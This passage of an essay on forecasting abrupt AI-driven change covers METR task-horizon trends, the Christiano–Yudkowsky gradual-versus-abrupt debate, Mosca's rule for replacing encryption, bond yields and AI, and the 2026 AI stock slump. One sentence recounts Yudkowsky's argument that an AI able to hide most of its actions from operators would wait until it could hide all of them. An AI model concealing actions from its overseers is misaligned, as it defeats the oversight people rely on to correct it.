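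| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 months (September 2028) | 43 months (June 2030) |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 34 months (September 2029) | 67 months (June 2032) |

The possible dates span almost five years, although the trend in every case is perfectly smooth. A tenfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast date by one year at the faster rate and by nearly two at the slower rate. Most of the uncertainty in the formula for a collapsing currency peg came from how fast credit would grow, but here it comes from both the rate and the threshold, and nobody has measured the threshold. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite task length would correspond to an automated coder.

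Errors in measuring today's horizon matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current rate of growth, an error that large would move every date by about four months.

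The doubling time is uncertain because it has changed before. Greenblatt estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its estimates in early 2026, calculated tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as one training method ran out of room to grow. The November figures do not show a slowdown yet.

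An unknown threshold resembles the hidden barrier at which a firm defaults. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that the effect will begin at some task length between a work-month and ten work-years, and 30% sure that longer tasks will never cause it. Suppose also that, if the threshold exists, every date between nine and 34 months from now is equally likely. At the start of that period, the chance of the effect within six months is 17%. If nothing has happened two years from now, the forecaster should be only 49% sure that the threshold exists, but the chance for the following six months rises to 28%.

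Forecasters can reduce the uncertainty by choosing a measure closer to the effect they care about. Lifland and colleagues now prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 in August and thought that an automated coder would correspond to about 20. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, it will grow from 1 to 19 in 21 months, reaching the threshold in May 2028. Lifland and colleagues consider the uplift threshold much less uncertain than the task-length threshold. But today's uplift is harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported a factor of 4 in a survey, while a METR study of programmers found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believed was too low.

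### The gradual view and the abrupt view

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that AI will be very powerful before it becomes incredibly powerful, and that the weaker version will already transform the world. He reasoned that companies competing to make AI useful will capture large gains along the way, so the gains will not all arrive at once with a later system. As a test, he predicted that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth averaging 19% a year, compared with around 3% now.

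Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, answered Christiano in an exchange the two published in 2021. He did not deny that every machine has precursors, but argued that they can have far less effect than what follows. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced almost no power. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. An AI able to hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to hold off acting until it could hide all of them. He expected regulation and habit to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, so that output would stay close to its trend until the world changed abruptly.

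Christiano replies to the chimpanzee comparison that evolution did not select animals for usefulness, whereas engineers are trying to make AI useful. This weakens the comparison, but it doesn't apply to the reactor example, because the reactor's engineers were also trying to make something useful.

Recent evidence partly supports each side. The smooth growth of time horizons supports Christiano, as does evidence that AI is less useful at work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the tasks that AI completes inside two companies, at 80% reliability. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times longer than those at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. At the current doubling rate, a 33-fold gap means a lag of about 18 months, or more if real use improves more slowly than test results, as Naam finds. Models also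 do poorly at judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The best evidence for the abrupt view is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. If better AI shortens the time to the next improvement, the doubling time in the formula shrinks as the horizon grows, and the later dates in the table move closer together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop this speedup. The autumn's mathematical result also fits Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds, since test scores had risen for years before AI settled a problem from 1859.

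Christiano once put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky by only about two to one, and gradual progress that was faster than Christiano expected would explain it equally well.

Their disagreement is partly about what to measure. A discontinuity is a change much larger or faster than the preceding trend suggested, and a smooth trend in the length of tasks AI can complete can produce one in hospitals or armies. Forecasters who track only task length may predict it accurately and still be surprised by its effects on these institutions.

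### Where AI could behave like a bank run

In a speculative attack, a central bank loses its reserves sooner because people expect it to run out. AI has no equivalent, because expecting a model to do a month's work doesn't make it able to. Expectations affect AI capabilities more slowly, through the money investors provide for chips and power stations.

AI adoption is more like a run, because each firm that adopts AI adds to the pressure on the rest. A law firm may avoid AI until its competitors' prices force it to follow. Kuran's ten citizens had similar thresholds, and a tiny change in one citizen's threshold was enough to start a revolt. Firms' thresholds are just as hard to see from outside. A pause in AI development has the same structure. Lifland and colleagues want the leading companies to stop together. If each company would stop only when the others did, either racing or pausing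 could last, and the capability trend does not determine which happens.

If customers believed that AI had broken a bank's security, they could start an ordinary bank run, withdrawing as quickly as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did, even if they were wrong. Deposit insurance would reassure them less if they also doubted the bank's records of their deposits.

Official intervention can delay an abrupt change in AI, as it delayed Greece's default. Most published dates for AI changes leave out intervention, as does the condition in the November update. Someone who sees a 60% chance of a change by 2028 without intervention, and a 30% chance of an intervention that would delay it past 2028, should forecast 42% (0.6 × 0.7). *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes this mistake in forecasts of the Covid pandemic. They overestimated the difference between countries with and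 without lockdowns because they didn't account for people choosing to stay home when hospitals filled up. Some AI forecasters similarly failed to foresee how much ChatGPT would alarm the public.

### Warnings that come too early

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later helped write *AI 2027*, has defended people whose warnings repeatedly fail to come true. In his example (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024), a patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that it might not be safe, but the patient takes it without harm. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that someone who warns that an eventual danger might arrive now has not made a failed prediction if it doesn't.

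Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that failed warnings must be some evidence against the predicted event, just as each year without a collapse makes it less likely that an institution is doomed.

Surviving several doses of a drug can make it less likely that the drug is dangerous at all, but more likely that the next dose kills. Suppose a doctor gives a 30% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose, and a 10% chance to each of seven increasing doses being the lowest that kills, starting with 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 mg. After the patient survives the first three, the chance that the drug is dangerous at all falls from 70% to 57%, while the chance that the next dose kills rises from 10% to 14%.

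This defense works only for a doctor who gave each dose a low probability of causing death. One who put that probability at 50% for each of the three doses would have had only a one in eight chance of seeing all three pass safely, and deserves much less trust afterwards. Some readers complained that warnings about highly advanced AI give no date or level of capability. Such a warning can never be proved wrong, so people can't use it to decide when to act. Greenspan's remark that a Greek exit was a matter of time had much the same problem. *AI 2027* avoids this by publishing percentiles, and Anthropic does so to a lesser degree by forecasting very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that Anthropic's forecast will be clearly wrong by the middle of that year.

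### When to replace a code that will fail

Cryptographers have had to plan for an abrupt failure of unknown date since 1994. That year, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems that much of the internet's encryption relies on, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. These problems are extremely hard for ordinary computers, and a quantum computer able to break the encryption would have to be far larger than existing ones. In a 2024 survey by Michele Mosca and Marco Piani, experts' average estimate of the chance of such a machine within ten years was between about 19% and 34%, depending on how one read their answers.

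Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, had already proposed a rule that doesn't require a date. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the number of years an organization needs to replace its encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the old kind. The organization is too late if

x + y > z.

An adversary can copy encrypted messages now and read them once the code is broken. If the changeover to a new system takes y years and each message must stay secret for x years, the last message sent under the old system must stay secret until x + y years from now. If x is 10, y is 7 and the old code is broken in z = 15 years, messages from the last two years of the changeover will become readable while they still matter. Spies who expect the code to fail have a reason to act before it does, as do speculators who expect a currency peg to collapse.

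Nobody knows z, but an organization can estimate the probability that z is less than x + y and decide whether that risk is acceptable. The table uses a hazard rate of 0.03 a year for quantum computers, which is within the survey's range. The last column adds an illustrative 0.1 a year for AI finding a mathematical shortcut.

| What the code protects | Secrecy needed (x) | Replacement time (y) | Chance of being too late, quantum computers only | With AI as well |
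|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 10 years | 7 years | 40% | 89% |
| Medical records | 10 years | 1 year | 28% | 76% |
| Digital signatures | None | 7 years | 19% | 60% |
| Digital signatures | None | 1 year | 3% | 12% |

Replacing the older methods quickly helps signatures much more than records, because it can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The American standards agency, NIST, published its first "post-quantum" replacements in August 2024 and proposed ending use of the older methods by 2035. That timetable was a reasonable response to the risk from quantum computers alone.

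On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to the new standards. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI explaining why. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed." The companies say the new standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected and the public faces no immediate threat.

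The NSA on its own called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, but it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was imminent.

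The companies' plans are probably better evidence than their wording. They had expected to replace their encryption several years from now. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and they say in their statement that they will start with critical systems. In Mosca's terms, they have cut y to little more than six months, which is an expensive step to take if they still thought z was likely to be ten years or more.

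The case fits Branwen's pattern, with one addition. Cryptographers were right that some of the old codes would prove weak, but they expected the threat to come from a different machine. Their preparations were still useful because the replacement codes did not depend on which machine posed the threat. Mosca's rule also applies whichever machine it is, as long as z covers every way of breaking the code. A planner who estimated z only from progress in quantum computing would have set the deadline too late.

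A forecast that AI would break widely used encryption by the end of 2026 would be hard to score. The companies have named no algorithm, and a weakness may make a code easier to attack without making an attack practical. The companies are also withholding the dates of their discoveries, and they point out that laboratories outside the United States do such research too. Somebody else may have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet. If so, z had already passed for the messages they copied.

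## Markets and the predicted AI bust, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who believes a published date for an AI transformation can bet on it in the bond market. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued in an essay in early 2023 that interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make the world much richer or to wipe out humanity. People who expect to be far richer or dead in ten years have little or no reason to save now, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay more for money. Long-term rates were low at the time, so investors either did not expect such a change soon or were making a very expensive mistake.

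### From AI dates to interest rates

The argument starts from the Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation); ρ is how much people discount the future, including for their risk of dying; σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption; and g is the growth rate. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the usual benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

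Since nobody is certain this will happen, Chow and colleagues also built a model in which a transformation has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The table shows how much various beliefs would have raised the 30-year real rate in early 2023. The yearly chances are approximate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Chance per year | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
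|---|---|---|
| 50% by 2027 | 13% | 13.0 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 7% | 6.5 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 2–4% | 3.1 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1% | 1.1 points |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

The last two columns nearly match. Twenty years of 30% growth would make people almost 200 times richer, so a bond payment would be worth very little to them, and it would be worth nothing to lenders who had died. Lenders in the model therefore treat a transformation like a default in which they recover nothing, and they demand extra interest roughly equal to the transformation's hazard rate.

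The American 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% on March 31, 2026, when Halperin discussed the argument in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). If AI explained the whole increase, the implied hazard rate would be about 0.012 a year, or an 11% chance within ten years. Halperin thinks monetary policy is the more likely explanation. He takes the rate as evidence against 30% growth in the next decade or so, but not against 5% growth, which would be hard to detect.

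The model is too imprecise to support finer conclusions. Assuming no chance of transformative AI, it predicted a real rate of 2.8% in early 2023, 1.2 points above the actual rate. That error is as large as the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) also describes cases in which rates would not rise. AI might create new products that keep extra money valuable however rich people become, or people might care only about being richer than their neighbors. Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates, because people save in case things go badly. In the simplest version, this lowers the real rate by half the variance of growth. If expected growth rose from 2% to 4% but its standard deviation rose from zero to 20 percentage points a year, the real rate would still be 3%.

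### Whether low rates show disbelief

An investor who thinks interest rates are too low can sell long-term government bonds short. Chow and colleagues estimated that a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of one fund of long-dated bonds by about 60%. The investor can profit once others start to expect an AI transformation, even if it hasn't happened yet. But rates may fall first and force her to close the position at a loss, a danger that ruined many early short sellers. She also gains nothing if AI kills everyone before other investors change their minds, and little if it makes everyone rich before she spends her winnings.

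She could instead borrow at a low fixed rate and spend the money now, which benefits her even if the market never corrects itself. But few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at anything like the government's rate. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence of disbelief than they would be if such borrowing were easy.

People who made the bet in early 2023 had probably made money by March 2026. The rise from 1.6% to 2.75% would have cut the price of a similar fund by about a fifth, before interest and inflation adjustments. If Halperin is right about what caused the rise, their profit came from something other than AI.

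*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; latest version July 2026) tests whether bond investors pay attention to AI by examining US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around 17 releases when forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier.

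Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates 5,000 times to check whether chance could explain the pattern. After adjusting for the number of different bonds they tested, they found that movements as large as those within 15 trading days of a release would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For movements within 30 trading days, the figure was 13%. This is moderate evidence that investors react to AI news. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi had reported similar falls, including in company bond yields.

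The fall in yields is puzzling because news of faster progress should raise them if investors think as Chow and colleagues describe. Each release may have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of extreme outcomes, by an average of 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the total decline would be about three points. Investors would therefore have had to start with a yearly probability of at least about 3%, which is difficult to reconcile with a real rate of 1.6% in 2022.

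Lustig, Kung and Paron offer a more plausible explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American debt. This accounts less directly for the fall in company bond yields. Another possible explanation is that AI's profits will go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds. The asset manager PIMCO similarly expects, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, that AI may lower rates for some years even if it eventually raises growth. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download, so investors may care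 who will profit as well as how fast AI is improving.

If any of these explanations is right, low rates are compatible with a belief that AI will matter a great deal. They are still hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in a transformation within five years, because the model implies that such a belief would raise rates by 13 points, and rates instead fell by about a tenth of a point around releases.

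### Predictions of a bust

Other forecasters expected the investment boom itself to collapse. In September 2023 the investment firm Research Affiliates called Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, a textbook case of a "big market delusion." Nvidia was then worth a little over $1 trillion. In 2024 Capital Economics, a London research firm, forecast that enthusiasm for AI would lift American shares until the end of 2025 and that the bubble would burst in 2026.

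Central banks warned of the danger without predicting when it would arrive. The Bank of England said in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported that AI companies were relying more on debt and less on their own cash. Lenders charged these companies about the same as other borrowers, although shareholders were paying prices that assumed exceptional growth, so either the lenders or the shareholders were probably misjudging them.

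CitriniResearch presents *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) as a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, the market peaks in October 2026 and crashes in November 2027. In SETN's *AI泡沫要爆了？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, an expert expected the bubble to burst in 2027 at the earliest. In *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (2026), Minevich expects a wave of distressed data center projects between 2028 and 2031.

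| Published | Forecaster | When the bust comes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Research Affiliates | No date |
| 2024 | Capital Economics | 2026 |
| October 2025 | Bank of England | No date |
| January 2026 | Bank for International Settlements | No date |
| February 2026 | CitriniResearch (scenario) | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Expert in SETN | 2027 at the earliest |
| November 2026 | Minevich | 2028 to 2031 |

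Nvidia's shares reached a record on October 6, 2026. *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record* (Puri, 2026) reports the company's loss in value a month later, and by mid-November the loss was nearly $2 trillion, or more than 30%. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) names three triggers: a board investigation into chief executive Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and a high inflation figure. None of them concerned demand for AI, so even a perfect forecast of that demand would not have predicted the date of the fall. Huang resigned on November 12 and was back in the job on November 23.

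Nvidia's sales kept growing while its shares fell. On November 17 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). That afternoon the S&P 500 index of large American companies stood at about 7,317 (Phillips, *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour*, 2026). This was about 7% higher than at the end of 2025 and 8% higher than on the day of the Bank of England's warning.

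Capital Economics was therefore right if a 30% fall in the leading AI share counts as a bust, but wrong if a bust requires a collapse in AI spending or the whole stock market. Warnings also tend to multiply after prices have fallen. The economist Nouriel Roubini, known for foreseeing the 2008 crisis, warned of an AI bubble on December 2, eight weeks after Nvidia's peak, in bankingnews.gr's *Έρχεται νέο κραχ τύπου dot com;* (2026).

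### Who could stop paying, and who could step in

Labia (2026), in *Economic view*, argues that the fall in technology shares exposed the boom's dependence on borrowed money. Minevich cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $570 billion in new AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice the amount in 2025. Investor funding for AI companies fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter to $103.3 billion in the third, though a few very large deals can dominate such totals.

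The clearest signs of trouble were at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power from data centers full of Nvidia chips. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). Bonds it sold in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% in mid-October, when the average yield on risky companies' bonds was 8.41% (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026).

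Mark (2026) reported in *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* that insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost between 11% and 12% of the insured amount a year. If creditors recover 40% after a default, a cost of 12% implies a hazard rate of 0.12/0.6, or 0.2 a year. This gives a 63% chance of default within five years, close to the figure Minevich takes from Reuters, but only an 18% chance within one year. If creditors recover 20%, the five-year chance is 53%.

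CoreWeave's bondholders, like Detroit's, cannot demand repayment before the bonds fall due. But a city can usually get through a bad year without much new borrowing, and CoreWeave could not easily do so because it planned to spend at least $30 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, more than twice its expected revenue. If its interest rate rose from 9.675% to 15%, every $10 billion it borrowed would cost about $530 million more a year. A collapse could therefore start with lenders refusing new loans. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, could stop lending even if their investors had no right to withdraw. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that called the week CoreWeave's bonds fell one of the clearest tests of such lending so far.

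Promised investments can also shrink without anyone breaking a contract. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, but early in 2026 it invested $30 billion instead. Money raised by selling shares to the public is safer, because shareholders cannot ask the company to return it. CoreWeave listed its shares in March 2025, and Anthropic filed an amended prospectus on November 10, 2026, while Nvidia's shares were falling.

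Nvidia is the most likely rescuer. It has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity through 2032, and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data center for OpenAI. It could afford to save CoreWeave today, since its profit of $65.3 billion in one quarter is nearly twice CoreWeave's debt. But the agreement with CoreWeave initially covered only $6.3 billion. Nvidia would also have to honor such promises when demand for AI computing and its own profits were both falling, and it cannot create money to do so, as a central bank can.

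The US government could also step in. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centers, then took the remark back, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. Greece's lenders also made firm statements, but those statements poorly predicted what the lenders did when a default was close.

### Bets against the boom

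An investor who shorted Nvidia when it first reached $1 trillion, in May 2023, would have been right that a large fall was coming but would still have lost more than three times the original stake, because the company was worth more than $4 trillion even after its shares fell in 2026. Shorting CoreWeave was also dangerous, although it was a much weaker company. Its shares rose from $40 at listing to $187 less than three months later.

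Michael Burry had nearly lost his clients before his bet against American housing paid off. At the end of September 2023, his fund held options that would gain value if a group of semiconductor shares fell. Options limit the buyer's loss to the price paid. By the end of the year, the shares had risen by about a fifth and the fund no longer held the options.

In November 2025 he disclosed bets against Nvidia and the software company Palantir. He had paid $9.2 million, or $1.84 a share, for the right to sell five million Palantir shares at $50 each until January 2027. If he held the options until they expired, he would profit only if the share price fell below $48.16. The price was about $182 at the end of September 2025, so it had to fall 74% in less than 16 months. A smaller, earlier fall could also have let him sell the options at a profit. In November he also told his clients that he would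 return their money, so they could not force him to close his bets early.

A bet against CoreWeave's bonds worked much faster. An investor who sold them short in June 2026 could have bought them back in mid-October for as little as about 75% of face value, after paying roughly 3% in interest. The same bet was less attractive in April, when demand was strong enough for CoreWeave to enlarge a bond sale, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026).

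### Chegg and the software companies

Some investors bet instead on which companies AI would destroy. Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, became the standard example. On May 1, 2023, it told investors that ChatGPT was reducing its number of new customers. Its shares fell 48% the next day, to about $9.

| Year | Revenue | Change | Share price at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $767 million | | $25 |
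| 2023 | $716 million | −7% | $11 |
| 2024 | $618 million | −14% | $1.60 |
| 2025 | About $377 million | −39% | About $1 |

Chegg's share price halved in a day in 2023, but its annual revenue did not fall to half its 2022 level until 2025. The 2023 fall was still too small, because someone who shorted the shares afterward, at $9, would have gained about 80% by the end of 2024. Chegg also had problems besides ChatGPT, since its shares had halved in one day in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

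A company's revenue can rise after its share price falls. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, when its new chatbot made a mistake in an advertisement and investors feared that ChatGPT would take over web searches. Alphabet's revenue rose from $283 billion in 2022 to more than $400 billion in 2025.

In early 2026 investors sold shares in many software companies whose revenue was still growing. Shares in ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, fell about 10% on January 29, the day after it reported a 21% rise in subscription revenue. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16% on February 3, after Anthropic released a tool for legal work.

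Such falls can be reasonable even if nobody knows when the damage will come. Suppose a company earns 10 a year with no growth, and investors want a return of 8%. It is worth 10/0.08, or 125. If they now put the hazard rate of AI wiping out its business at 0.05 a year, it is worth 10/(0.08 + 0.05), or 77. The price falls by 38% at once, even though earnings are unchanged and the company will most likely survive for another decade.

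CitriniResearch published its scenario on Sunday, February 22, 2026. In it, companies cut staff, spend the savings on better AI, and can then cut more, while people who have lost good jobs spend less. ServiceNow charges by the number of users, so a customer that dismisses 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licenses. In the scenario, ServiceNow's growth slumps in October 2026, nine months after its shares actually fell. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak. The ten-year interest rate falls from 4.3% to 3.2% because the shrinking consumer economy outweighs the growth in output, which Chow and colleagues argue would raise rates.

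The S&P 500 fell by about 1% the next day. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin, said the market had "allegedly" responded to the essay. A new American tariff announced that weekend gave investors another reason to sell. But American Express and DoorDash, which the scenario names as victims, each fell by about 7%, and a tariff does not easily explain that. The essay contained no new figures about either company. Halperin was also unconvinced by the essay's economics, because the income from whatever AI produces has to go to someone, who can spend it.

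The scenario's S&P 500 approaches 8,000 in October 2026. The actual index was at about 7,632 on November 11, and Nvidia's shares had peaked in October. These similarities are weak support for the rest of the timetable, because companies like Nvidia keep thriving in the scenario while the consumer economy fails, whereas Nvidia's shares were among those that fell most in the autumn of 2026.
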